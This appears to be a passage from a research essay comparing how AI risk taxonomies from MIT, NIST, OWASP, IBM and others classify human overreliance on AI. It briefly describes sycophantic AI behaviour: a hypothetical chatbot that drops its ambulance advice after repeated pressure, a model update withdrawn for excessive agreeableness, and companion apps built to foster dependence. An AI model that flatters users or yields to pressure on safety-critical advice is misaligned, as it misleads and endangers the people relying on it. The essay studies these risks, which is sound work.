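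One difference is that 5.1 concerns people who use AI, while 5.2 can also apply to someone who has never used it, such as a job applicant whom a company's software rejects. But the two overlap when a user willingly gives up decisions. Slattery and colleagues mention people who rely on AI for choices about careers and relationships under 5.2, and people so dependent on an AI system that they can no longer decide freely under 5.1. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, and does whatever it recommends, could fit either category.

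The three kinds of overreliance also fall under different subdomains. Emotional dependence clearly belongs in 5.1. Skill loss fits 5.2 better, even though researchers often call it overreliance, as Romańczyk did when he speculated about why endoscopists had found fewer adenomas. Error acceptance, the kind that experimenters have measured most directly, doesn't clearly fit either one. The short definition of 5.1 covers inappropriate use in critical situations, but it doesn't mention believing a wrong answer to an ordinary question. That case fits subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", at least as well.

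### How many lists mention it

In the 2026 version, about a third of the documents mention overreliance and unsafe use, although it accounts for only 4% of the risks.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | 777 | 1,725 |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use: share of documents | 24% | 33% |
| 5.1: share of risks | 5% | 4% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy: share of documents | 27% | 34% |
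| 5.2: share of risks | 4% | 3% |
| Domain 5 as a whole: share of documents | 41% | 52% |
| Domain 5 as a whole: share of risks | 8% | 7% |

A document that lists six varieties of overreliance counts once towards the share of documents but adds six entries to the share of risks. Subdomain 5.1 grew from about 10 documents to about 24, and from about 40 entries to between 60 and 70. Its share of entries fell only because the database more than doubled in size, and the percentages are so rounded that the real fall could be tiny.

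The share of documents that discuss Domain 5, human-computer interaction, rose by 11 percentage points, more than for any other domain. In their table of each document's coverage, Slattery and colleagues list 17 of the original 43 documents as discussing it, compared with 21 of the 31 that they added later.

However, the first 43 documents came mainly from the literature search, its citations and the experts consulted at the time, but since then the team has reviewed suggestions from experts, authors and members of the public twice a year. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents recommended between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of the 78 recommended between then and December 2025. The additions include broad reports by the American standards agency NIST, the British government and IBM, all of which discuss human-computer interaction. Broad reports are likely to touch on most domains, so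 part of the rise may reflect the sort of document that people recommend.

Broader documents probably don't explain the whole increase, because they should have raised misinformation too, which started from a similar level and rose only from 44% of documents to 47%. Writers of general risk lists also seem to be paying more attention to how people use and depend on AI, which would be natural once hundreds of millions of people had access to chatbots. Readers can't confirm this from the repository, because its team hasn't repeated the original search and the people who recommend documents may have their own interests.

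### One case under four codes

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks belong to several of their overlapping domains, but each risk has only one domain code in the database. One of three coders assigned each risk to the subdomain that seemed most relevant and discussed difficult cases with the team.

A hypothetical case shows how this rule affects the classification of overreliance. A man having a heart attack describes his chest pain to a chatbot, the chatbot calls it indigestion, and he stays at home. The most suitable code depends on the other details of the case.

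| What else happened | Most suitable code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The man looked up his symptoms once, and the chatbot stated confidently that pain of this kind comes from the stomach. | 3.1 False or misleading information | The system gave incorrect information by accident, and he acted on a false belief. |
| The chatbot was a clinic's symptom checker, designed to recognise emergencies, but his symptoms were unlike any in its training data. | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | The system failed at the job it was meant to do. |
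| The chatbot first told him to call an ambulance. He had confided in it every night for months, and he kept asking until it agreed that the pain was probably indigestion. | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | He trusted a companion in an emergency that it was not fit to handle. |
| The ambulance service had replaced its call handlers with the chatbot, and nobody on duty could overrule its decision. | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | An organisation had handed a key decision to an AI system, and he had no way to challenge it. |

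Coders could disagree even about these versions. If the symptom checker failed because its training data contained few people like him, subdomain 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups", would also be a candidate. In the version with the nightly conversations, the chatbot eventually gave him false information, so a coder could justify choosing subdomain 3.1.

The simplest version of the story is the hardest to code because it involves false information, a lack of capability and unsafe use all at once. A general-purpose chatbot gives a wrong answer because it isn't good enough at medicine, and the man believes it when he should have called for help. The coder has to pick one category, and the team's policy was to code each risk as its source presented it. If the source says that chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the risk will probably go under 3.1. If it says that people trust chatbots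 in medical emergencies, the same event will go under 5.1.

Users can accept a wrong output only if a system has produced one, so every case of error acceptance also involves false information or a system failure and could be coded as that instead. Emotional dependence doesn't require a wrong output and has fewer competing codes. Because each risk gets only one code, 5.1 may contain relatively more emotional dependence and less error acceptance than the lists describe.

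The definitions suggest a rough test, which is to ask what would have prevented the harm. If a correct answer would have been enough, 3.1 or 7.3 is a reasonable choice. If the man should not have asked a chatbot at all, the case belongs in 5.1. If the remedy is to put a person back in charge of the decision, it belongs in 5.2. In the simplest version of the case, either a better chatbot or a more cautious man would have prevented the harm, so the test gives no single answer. A search of the repository for overreliance therefore needs to cover 3.1 and 7.3 as well as 5.1.

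### Overreliance in reported incidents

The AI Incident Database, which Ibrahim and colleagues searched, also classifies incidents automatically by the repository's seven domains. Five domains account for 948 of the 988 coded incidents. Human-computer interaction and one other domain share the remaining 40, so human-computer interaction accounts for at most about 4% of coded incidents.

Ibrahim and colleagues regularly found overreliance in the same database, so the reason may not be that it seldom causes incidents. They looked for any case in which people had failed to check the AI properly, whereas a coder assigning a domain decides what the incident is mainly about. The case of the lawyers who cited six invented court cases would count in their search, but a coder could easily classify it under misinformation.

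Error acceptance therefore seems more likely to be recorded under other codes than to be rare. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both results depend on software that reads incident reports, and a report may not mention whether anyone had a chance to check the output. A better test would be to count the incidents coded as misinformation or system failure in which a person could reasonably have caught the mistake. If there were many, the low count for human-computer interaction would mostly be a result of how incidents were coded.

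Better coding would help little with emotional dependence and skill loss, because these seldom produce a reportable event and coding can't add incidents that nobody submitted. A company that used these counts to allocate its safety budget would have little reason to worry about either problem, even if both were common among its customers.

### How far to rely on the codes

Nobody outside the team has formally tested whether different people would give the same risk the same code. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which coders working separately agree. They also say that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced the chance of bias or error. The team did test agreement when choosing the documents, and the two screeners agreed on 21 of 23. But deciding whether a paper contains a taxonomy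 of AI risks is easier than deciding whether a wrong answer that a user trusted belongs in 3.1 or 5.1.

Small subdomains are especially sensitive to such decisions. The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks in the Domain Taxonomy, roughly 60 of them in subdomain 5.1. If a second coder moved just 20 entries there from misinformation and system failures, the subdomain would grow by a third, to more than 5% of the coded risks. That shift would be as large as the apparent difference between the 2024 and 2026 editions. The same shift would hardly affect a large domain such as AI system safety, which holds 26% of the risks.

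The Causal Taxonomy's entity category is also limited, because it attributes a risk to a human, an AI system or something else. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from the interaction between people and AI systems rather than from either alone. Overreliance is a clear example. In the chest-pain case, the chatbot gave a confident answer and the man chose to believe it, and neither alone would have kept him at home.

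The repository also has no information about how likely each risk is, how severe it would be or how it interacts with the others. The 4% figure measures how often separate entries for overreliance appear in general lists. A risk that everyone mentions once can be more dangerous than one that a few people divide into twenty varieties. Judging whether overreliance deserves more attention than privacy, for example, requires a different kind of evidence.

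### How experts rated the danger

Some of the same researchers later asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the severity of the risks in the repository's 24 subdomains (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

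The experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and 111 of them rated overreliance and unsafe use. For each risk, they distributed 100 points across five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The levels ranged from negligible to catastrophic, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

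Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts, regardless of expertise, each chose the three risks that concerned them most.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for such differences. People may be swayed by prominent risks outside their own field, or they may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The scale gives some support to the second explanation, because it describes ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy, but has no column for loneliness, dependence or lost skills. An expert who thought chatbots would leave millions of people lonelier would have had trouble expressing that as a severity rating. Saeri and colleagues recognised a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems, which also had no column, and left that risk out of their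 main charts, but they treated overreliance like any other risk.

The low ranking looks even odder beside that of false or misleading information, which came fifth, with an average severity of 3.44 out of 5. In the chest-pain case, the false answer does no harm until the man relies on it. If both headings cover the same event, that event can't explain the gap of 15 places between them. The experts may have pictured false information as spreading through a whole society and overreliance as a problem for individual users. The two risks also had partly different raters, since only 71 experts claimed expertise in false information. A hospital would be wrong to conclude from the ranking that it should improve its software's accuracy but not help staff catch the remaining mistakes.

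The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with practical precautions. Catastrophic harm means a million deaths or a comparable disaster, so 5% is surprisingly high for overreliance, which is near the bottom of the list. Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Respondents who had to spread 100 points over five boxes may also have been reluctant to leave the last one almost empty. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages, though the gaps in the scale affect the order as well.

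The experts also rated how vulnerable different industries were to overreliance and unsafe use. They rated health care highly vulnerable, with a median of 4 out of 5. This fits the repository's example of a medical emergency and the evidence that doctors follow wrong alerts.

For nearly all the risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. It considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues first report that users have moderate responsibility at most, but later report that users have moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

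The difference matters more for overreliance than for most risks, because the user's conduct is part of the definition. The survey asked for a single rating of whether an actor ought to address a risk, whether it is able to, and how far it contributes to the harm. With overreliance, these criteria can apply to different actors. The man with chest pain contributed to the harm when he ignored the chatbot's first advice, but only the developer could have stopped the chatbot from changing its answer when he kept asking.

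## How other risk taxonomies classify the same problem

The MIT team took its heading for overreliance from Weidinger and colleagues, who saw it as a harm that arises when people talk to a machine that seems human. Other organisations have classified it as a poor arrangement of people and software, a defect in output, a security weakness or a threat to society. They often have the same events in mind, such as the legal brief that cited six invented court cases, but disagree about what went wrong.

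### A machine that seems human

Weidinger and colleagues argue in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) that, because people normally converse with other people, users may assume that a system which converses well also has empathy, sound reasoning or a stable identity. Users can assume this without believing that the system is human. The paper cites a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they know what it is. Such a user might ask a chatbot for psychotherapy, or come to trust it "blindly" and give up effective control. If this is right, a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" won't be enough to prevent overreliance, because the user already knows.

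The 2022 version of the taxonomy, as quoted in PromptRiskDB's *Risk area 5*, refers to "unsafe use due to users overestimating the model". According to Slattery and colleagues, Weidinger and colleagues marked this risk as "anticipated" and the spread of false or misleading information as "observed". The "anticipated" label was fair before ChatGPT came out, but it is out of date now that experimenters have watched people follow a chatbot's mistakes.

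The explanation fits emotional trust better than it fits many cases of error acceptance. People accept incorrect prescribing alerts without mistaking them for a person, and the *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its crew relied on a navigation system that had no human-like manner.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) consider a person's whole relationship with an assistant. They expect people to depend on assistants more deeply than on a navigation app, because an assistant can help with essential tasks in many parts of life and remember earlier conversations. They distinguish "material dependence" from emotional entanglement, which supports reading the same phrase in MIT's definition as practical dependence.

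They loosely define emotional dependence as an attachment that makes it hard or impossible for a user to part with the assistant. They worry most that such a user can no longer decide freely, because the attachment can be a means of manipulating or even coercing them, sometimes without any developer intending it. They consider the relationship more unequal than most human ones, since the user can't sway an assistant by showing disappointment or anger. They recommend that developers not design assistants to create dependence, for instance by having an assistant claim it missed the user. They also suggest adopting norms from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance.

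Gabriel and colleagues treat bad advice as a separate risk and want researchers to test both the model's accuracy and users' willingness to follow its advice. They also worry that an assistant that always agrees will deprive people of challenges that help them grow. This resembles skill loss, but the skills at risk are getting on with other people and questioning one's own assumptions.

More recent work divides the subject further. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) separates epistemic harms, in which a system affirms a false belief to remain agreeable, from affective, relational and autonomy harms. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) sort 21 concerns into five categories. These distinctions are useful for chatbots, but both papers focus on human-like systems, so the prescribing alert does not clearly fit either classification.

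### A poor arrangement of people and software

NIST, the American standards agency, names 12 risks in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). One is "Human-AI Configuration", which covers arrangements or interactions that lead people to anthropomorphise a system inappropriately, overrely on it or become emotionally entangled with it. It also covers underreliance, in which people are unjustifiably reluctant to use a system (algorithmic aversion) and may miss out on its benefits.

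Unlike Weidinger and colleagues, NIST says people may come to rely too much on generative AI because it is complex and increasingly reliable. This would explain the prescribing alert, and it implies that better systems may get less scrutiny. The word "configuration" suggests that NIST is also concerned with how an organisation divides work between people and software, including who checks what and when. But the description is mostly about what users know and believe, so it would be little help to a hospital that wanted to redesign its checks.

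The invented citations would come under two of NIST's risks. NIST lists confabulation, the confident presentation of false content, as a separate risk and says that automation bias can make it worse. It also discusses overreliance under harmful bias, warning that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for every group. None of the 12 definitions mentions skill loss.

In a footnote, NIST offers one possible way to group the 12 risks. It puts confabulation under technical risks and Human-AI Configuration under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", along with abusive imagery and information about chemical weapons. An organisation that adopted this grouping would have trouble explaining to its staff why emotional attachment to a chatbot and attempts to make nerve gas belong in the same category. NIST says the grouping is optional and that some risks cut across it.

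### A defect in the output

IBM's AI Risk Atlas has an entry called "Over- or under-reliance". IBM lists it among "output risks", under value alignment, according to PromptRiskDB's *Over- or under-reliance*, a page in an online database that links AI risks to known methods of attack. IBM defines overreliance as trusting a model too much and accepting output that is "likely incorrect". The word "likely" makes this definition closer to Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, under which bad luck doesn't count as overreliance, than to the rate that experimenters count.

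The parent category is an odd fit for a definition about a person's decision, because one reader can trust an answer too much while another trusts the same answer too little. MIT's coders classified the cause of the risk in IBM's entry as "human".

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the ten main security risks in software built on LLMs. Overreliance was ninth on the 2023 list. The slides for the list's first version, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, describe "systems or people overly depending on LLMs without oversight". The later wording, in OWASP's *LLM09*, first describes an LLM that gives erroneous information in an authoritative manner, then mentions people who trust it. The 2025 entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, has a new title and describes overreliance as "a related issue". *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10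 for LLM Applications*, from the security company Tenable, treats the 2025 entry as an update of the old guidance. OWASP had therefore begun to shift attention from the user to the model under the old title, before it folded overreliance into misinformation.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to incidents from public vulnerability databases. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and this was the widest gap between the two for any risk on the list.

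The new entry covers wrong output that triggers a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If software acts on an answer before anyone has read it, nobody accepts a wrong output in the usual sense. The overreliance lies in the earlier decision to let the software act unchecked, which the 2023 phrase "systems or people" described rather well. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre still warns about overreliance by name and defines it in much the same way.

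### A threat to autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries support, classifies "risks to human autonomy" as systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market. It lists misleading advice separately, as a malfunction. According to Inside Privacy, the discussion of autonomy covers lost skills, automation bias and companion apps that may foster psychological dependence, and it cites the Polish colonoscopy study. Computer Weekly reports that it also covers weaker critical thinking and memory.

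This is the broadest category, and it fits skill loss especially well. It fits error acceptance less well, because a lawyer who trusts a false citation has still made their own decision, even though it was a bad one.

The same report describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) as guidance on documentation and copyright and, for the most advanced models, on evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and incident reporting. The description doesn't mention overreliance, so it is unclear from the report whether the code requires developers to assess it.

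### A pattern in a relationship

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) built the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which covers only AI companions. They argue that the usual test of overreliance, whether someone accepted a wrong output, has no equivalent when a person seeks comfort. In their view, reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They decline to specify how much comfort is too much.

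The researchers separate this behaviour from the harm that may follow. To identify the behaviours, they searched for research on dependence and attachment, kept 44 of about 600 candidate papers, and derived 14 behaviours that a reader could recognise in a transcript. They derived 35 kinds of harm from a separate set of 69 papers on relationships. They then applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding transcripts that were pure role-play. Three to five people coded each transcript independently before comparing notes.

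Agreement was good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 across 36 categories. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha could not be calculated for the other 13 categories because those harms never appeared in the conversations. No one has checked MIT's codes this rigorously.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5%. Much of the first figure reflects ordinary use of a companion app. Telling the AI about one's private life made up 35.5% of the coded instances, and treating it as a genuine companion made up another 26.7%, including a user who asked it about its "life as a spy". The behaviours closest to the definition were claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, statements that the user did not need other people, and compulsive returning, which together made up only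 22 of 1,711 instances. Five transcripts contained 61% of the turns that showed any of the behaviours, so a small number of intense relationships may matter more than the average.

One exchange supports the 2021 idea of mindless anthropomorphism. A user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and Replika replied with a question about the user's name. The user, who knew Replika wasn't human but was still hurt by the reply, angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

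The categories of behaviour and harm partly overlap. "Emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours, while "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms, where they make up 24 of the 117 instances. Some of the link between overreliance and harm could therefore come from counting similar things twice.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three open-source language models could recognise the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard. They chose the best combination using the same conversations on which they report its score, which inflates the result. The two exceptions were compulsive returning, which had only one example, and having no need of others, which had five. A company could probably detect compulsive returning more easily from login times than from what the user types.

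The test also used one positive example for every four negatives, a much higher share of positives than in real conversations. Under those conditions, a detector that finds 90% of the cases and is right in 90% of its alerts wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives. Users gave the AI authority over an emotional judgment in 87 of 12,726 turns, and at that frequency the same detector would raise about four false alarms for each correct one. The real figure might be better, because half of the negatives in the test were deliberately difficult. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their scores don't estimate precision in ordinary use, and they recommend acting on recurring patterns instead of single messages.

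### The taxonomies side by side

| Taxonomy | Date | Name used | Parent category | What goes wrong | Kinds covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* | 2021, revised 2022 | Overreliance or unsafe use | Human-computer interaction harms | Users overestimate a system that seems human | Mainly error acceptance, with unsafe use |
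| Gabriel and colleagues | 2024 | Emotional dependence; bad advice | Human-assistant interaction | The relationship harms users or limits their freedom | Emotional dependence, error acceptance |
| NIST | 2024 | Human-AI Configuration | None; one of 12 risks | People trust a system too much or too little, or become entangled with it | Error acceptance, emotional dependence |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas, as copied by PromptRiskDB | Undated | Over- or under-reliance | Output risks (value alignment) | People accept output that is probably wrong, or reject output they should trust | Error acceptance |
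| OWASP | 2023 | Overreliance | Security risks of LLM applications | People or systems use output without oversight | Error acceptance |
| OWASP | 2025 | Misinformation | Security risks of LLM applications | A model produces credible falsehoods | Error acceptance |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2026 | Risks to human autonomy | Systemic risks | People lose skills, defer to AI or depend on companions | All three |
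| Nguyen and colleagues | 2026 | Emotional overreliance | Relational risks | Reliance becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces autonomy | Emotional dependence |

Nearly every row includes error acceptance, but only one clearly includes skill loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the risks that 12 AI developers cover in their safety frameworks, and none names overreliance. Most focus on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that does AI research. Cohere comes closest, with a category for harm in ordinary use that includes insecure code.

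### How a category suggests a remedy

A parent category also suggests who should act. If the six invented citations are classified under misinformation, the problem is an unreliable model, and the natural response is for its developer to connect it to a legal database. If they are classified under configuration, the problem is that the law firm sent out a brief before anyone had looked up the cases, so the firm has to change how it works. Someone who classifies the case under autonomy might ask whether junior lawyers still learn to do research, which is a matter for law schools as much as for companies.

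OWASP's change of title allows a rough test of this idea, since the organisation and the problem stayed the same. The old entry's remedies began with reviewing output and checking it against trusted sources, and improving the model came third. The 2025 remedies begin with further training of the model and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers, and human checking comes third. But the new entry also recommends training users and human reviewers, which the old one didn't. The change of title seems to have altered the emphasis more than the content, and OWASP may not have meant the order as a ranking.

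PromptRiskDB suggests defences for each risk through the attack methods connected with it. IBM's entry on reliance has no connected attack, so its page lists no mitigations. Users can trust a system too much without anyone attacking it, so a tool organised around attacks can miss every remedy for overreliance.

The fixes available to a taxonomy's readers may also influence how it classifies a risk. OWASP writes for developers and security teams, who can improve a model's sources but can't rearrange a hospital's shifts, so it has good reason to choose a category they can act on. However, a hospital that adopts the same list and assumes that accuracy is the whole problem could overlook other causes, such as how it schedules shifts.

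Better accuracy is still a good remedy for error acceptance. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 20 questions out of 100 and the user accepted 15 of its mistakes. If the developer cuts the mistakes to five and the user stops checking, the user accepts only five. The overreliance rate has risen from 75% to 100%, yet the user is better off, provided the five remaining errors aren't much more harmful than the others. This argument doesn't apply to skill loss or emotional dependence.

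The NIST and IBM taxonomies have an advantage because they put underreliance in the same entry as overreliance. Under either one, a warning that frightens doctors into ignoring good AI advice would count as a failure. If overreliance were classified as misinformation, the same warning could count as a success, because fewer people would have believed something false.

### One scheme or several

Researchers can't measure whether overreliance is increasing by adding NIST's configuration problems to OWASP's misinformation incidents. A shared scheme would make such counts possible and make it harder for companies to shift responsibility to each other. At present, a developer can cite one taxonomy to argue that the user should have checked the answer, while the user's employer can cite another to argue that the model should have been right.

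The argument for having several schemes is that their users can change different things. A companion app could monitor for the 14 behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues describe, but a radiology department would have no use for most of them. A scheme detailed enough for both would be long, and a short one would probably merge the three kinds of overreliance again. Common codes can also hide disagreements. MIT's coders put the entries by IBM and by Weidinger and colleagues in the same subdomain, 5.1, although IBM calls the problem a risk of output and Weidinger and colleagues call it a harm of interaction.

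Several lists with a good map between them seem better than a single list. OWASP has started on one. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's profile. Such a map has to allow one entry to match several. OWASP's misinformation entry corresponds to both confabulation and Human-AI Configuration in NIST's profile, and a map with only the first link would leave out the user's belief in the false answer. Even a careful map can't supply a missing entry, and neither OWASP's 2025 entry nor NIST's 12 definitions covers a doctor who is losing a skill.

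## Whether the harm is intended or unintended

MIT's coders put IBM's entry on reliance and a section by Weidinger and colleagues in the same subdomain, 5.1, but recorded different causes for them. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the database, IBM's entry has the codes "human" and "unintentional", while the Weidinger section has "other" for both. Such labels can affect how people respond to a risk. A company that regards overreliance as unintended will probably train its staff or redesign a screen, while one that regards it as intended will look for a culprit.

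### What the codes record

Slattery and colleagues define entity and intent as follows.

| Category | Code | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "The risk is caused by a decision or action made by humans" |
| Entity | AI | "The risk is caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" |
| Entity | Other | People and AI systems cause the risk by interacting, "rather than either agent alone", or the source doesn't make clear who or what causes it |
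| Intent | Intentional | "The risk occurs due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | "The risk occurs due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | "The risk is presented as occurring without clearly specifying the intentionality" |

The coders recorded how each source presents a risk and tried not to infer anyone's motives. A risk described as users trusting chatbots too much should be coded "human", while one described as chatbots winning too much trust should be coded "AI", even if both descriptions refer to the same conversation. Counts of these codes therefore show how people describe risks, but are little evidence of what usually causes the harm.

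The team could code the causes of 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. It attributed 38% to humans, 42% to AI systems and 20% to something else. It classed 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other. The most common combination was people intentionally causing harm after deployment (18%), followed by AI systems unintentionally causing harm after deployment (14%). People unintentionally causing harm after deployment made up only 4%.

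The lists cover deliberate harm and AI malfunctions much more than ordinary people's mistakes. Subdomain 5.1 is an exception. It contains about 4% of the repository's risks, but the published percentages imply that it accounts for between a quarter and a half of the few risks in which people unintentionally cause harm after deployment.

### How the codes divide overreliance

Within 5.1, 58% of the risks are unintentional, 12% are intentional and 30% are other. The split by entity is less clear.

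| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 38% | 5% | 45% |
| AI | 7% | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| Other entity | 3% | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Total | 12% | 58% | 30% | 100% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The subdomain has only about 60 risks, so 2% is probably a single entry. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the literature on overreliance is more "contested" than that on most other risks, or that the risk itself is more complex.

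AI systems intentionally cause harm in more of these entries than people do, which is surprising because the definition of 5.1 mentions malicious actors who exploit users' trust. The coders probably put most such exploitation under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, where people intentionally cause the harm in 77% of the risks. If so, this partly explains the low figure for malicious people in 5.1.

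The entity code also depends on the choice of subdomain. AI systems cause 87% of the risks under false or misleading information, and humans cause 4%. In the earlier example of a man with chest pain who believes a chatbot's wrong answer, a coder who chooses misinformation will therefore usually blame the chatbot, while one who chooses overreliance is more likely to blame the man.

The definition of "other", taken literally, should cover most overreliance, because overreliance arises between a person and a system. Yet only 32% of the risks in 5.1 have that code. Slattery and colleagues explain that existing lists rarely discuss interactions between people and AI explicitly. A second definition, in their supplementary notes, omits interaction and limits "other" to cases where the cause is ambiguous or is neither a human nor an AI, so coders who followed it would have had less reason to use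 the code.

The different codes for IBM's entry and the one from Weidinger and colleagues can be defended because the entries differ in scope. The entry from Weidinger and colleagues is the heading for a whole area of risk, which covers privacy violations and stereotypes as well as unsafe use, so no single cause would fit. IBM's entry describes only people who trust a model too much or too little. An entry called "Overreliance" from Gabriel and colleagues is a fairer comparison with IBM's, and PromptRiskDB lists both as human and unintentional.

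Coding the IBM entry as "unintentional" still took some interpretation, because its description in IBM's AI Risk Atlas mentions that misplaced trust can lead to poor decisions but doesn't mention intent. A strict coder would have chosen "other". "Unintentional" is a sensible reading, since hardly anyone sets out to trust a machine too much, but some of the 58% may therefore reflect the coders' common sense more than the sources' content.

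Another entry describes people who have unrealistic expectations of AI systems and rely on them too much, partly because of misleading advertising. PromptRiskDB lists the entity as "other" and the intent as "unintentional". That intent label fits the customers, who didn't mean to misjudge the systems, but it leaves out the possibility that the advertisers may have known their claims were misleading.

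One document also has a large influence on the totals. PromptRiskDB lists codes for about 50 entries in 5.1, and more than a quarter of them come from Gabriel and colleagues, including three of the five intentional ones. If Gabriel and colleagues had combined their entries on manipulation into one, the share of intentional entries would have fallen noticeably, even with no change in anyone's view of overreliance. PromptRiskDB is a third-party copy, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends its own pages over such copies, so those pages are the better place to check the code for a particular entry.

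Software that codes real incidents rarely assigns "other" for intent. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, Simon Mylius used an automated method to apply the repository's codes to reported incidents. It classified 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other, which makes "other" about 1% of the total, compared with 30% in the repository. News reports often make it clear whether someone meant to do harm, which would explain some of the difference. But the software may also label incidents as intentional or unintentional when the report doesn't make the intent clear, so its results aren't necessarily more accurate.

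### Whose intention counts

Slattery and colleagues define intent by whether an outcome was expected when "an entity" pursued a goal, presumably the entity that caused the risk. But the category "human" covers people who choose poor training data, people who design a system maliciously and people who use the finished system improperly. All of them can be involved in the same case of overreliance, with different intentions.

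Suppose a charity gives lonely older people a companion app, and one man talks to it every night and eventually stops seeing his friends. He wanted company and didn't expect to lose his friends, so he didn't intend the harm. The developer wanted longer conversations and may have tested which replies kept people talking. The charity, as the deployer, wanted its clients to be less lonely, but someone there may have suspected that a few would withdraw. If a fraudster then poses as the companion and persuades the man to buy gift cards, the fraudster intends him to lose money.

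"Human, unintentional" describes the man accurately. But if the code always referred to the user, nearly every case of overreliance would be coded as unintentional, and a reader couldn't use the code to tell a careless company from a manipulative one.

An AI system's intentions are harder to interpret. An expert who reviewed a draft of the Causal Taxonomy objected to calling AI systems "actors", arguing that people use guns to kill but guns aren't actors. The team changed the word to "entity" but still allowed a risk to be both AI-caused and intentional. That combination may be useful for describing a system that plans ahead and deceives people. For a companion app that keeps users talking because its developer used conversation length as a training target, it is usually more informative to ask why the developer chose that target and what it knew about the effects.

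### Four ways dependence can arise

A developer can be ignorant of its users' dependence, careless about it, resigned to it or pleased by it.

Sometimes nobody expects people to become attached to a system. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Developers can't easily claim to be surprised now, after decades of research on how people respond to machines that talk.

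In other cases a developer fails to foresee dependence that a reasonably careful developer would have foreseen, mainly because it didn't look for it. For example, it might test a new version for accuracy but not for flattery. This gap became obvious in 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update for being too agreeable.

A developer may also foresee dependence and accept it as a side effect. For example, a company might let its chatbot remember earlier conversations because most users find this helpful, knowing that the feature will make some of them too attached. The company would prefer that nobody became dependent, but it keeps the feature anyway. Microsoft's guidance page *Overreliance on AI* tells product builders that people typically accept wrong output because a system's design makes errors hard to spot. A company that publishes such advice can hardly claim that it didn't foresee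 overreliance on its own products.

Finally, a developer may want people to depend on its product. The chatbots mentioned earlier that seem needy and make users feel obliged to check on them every day look like examples. A developer can seek this dependence without wanting users to suffer, and may think of it as loyalty.

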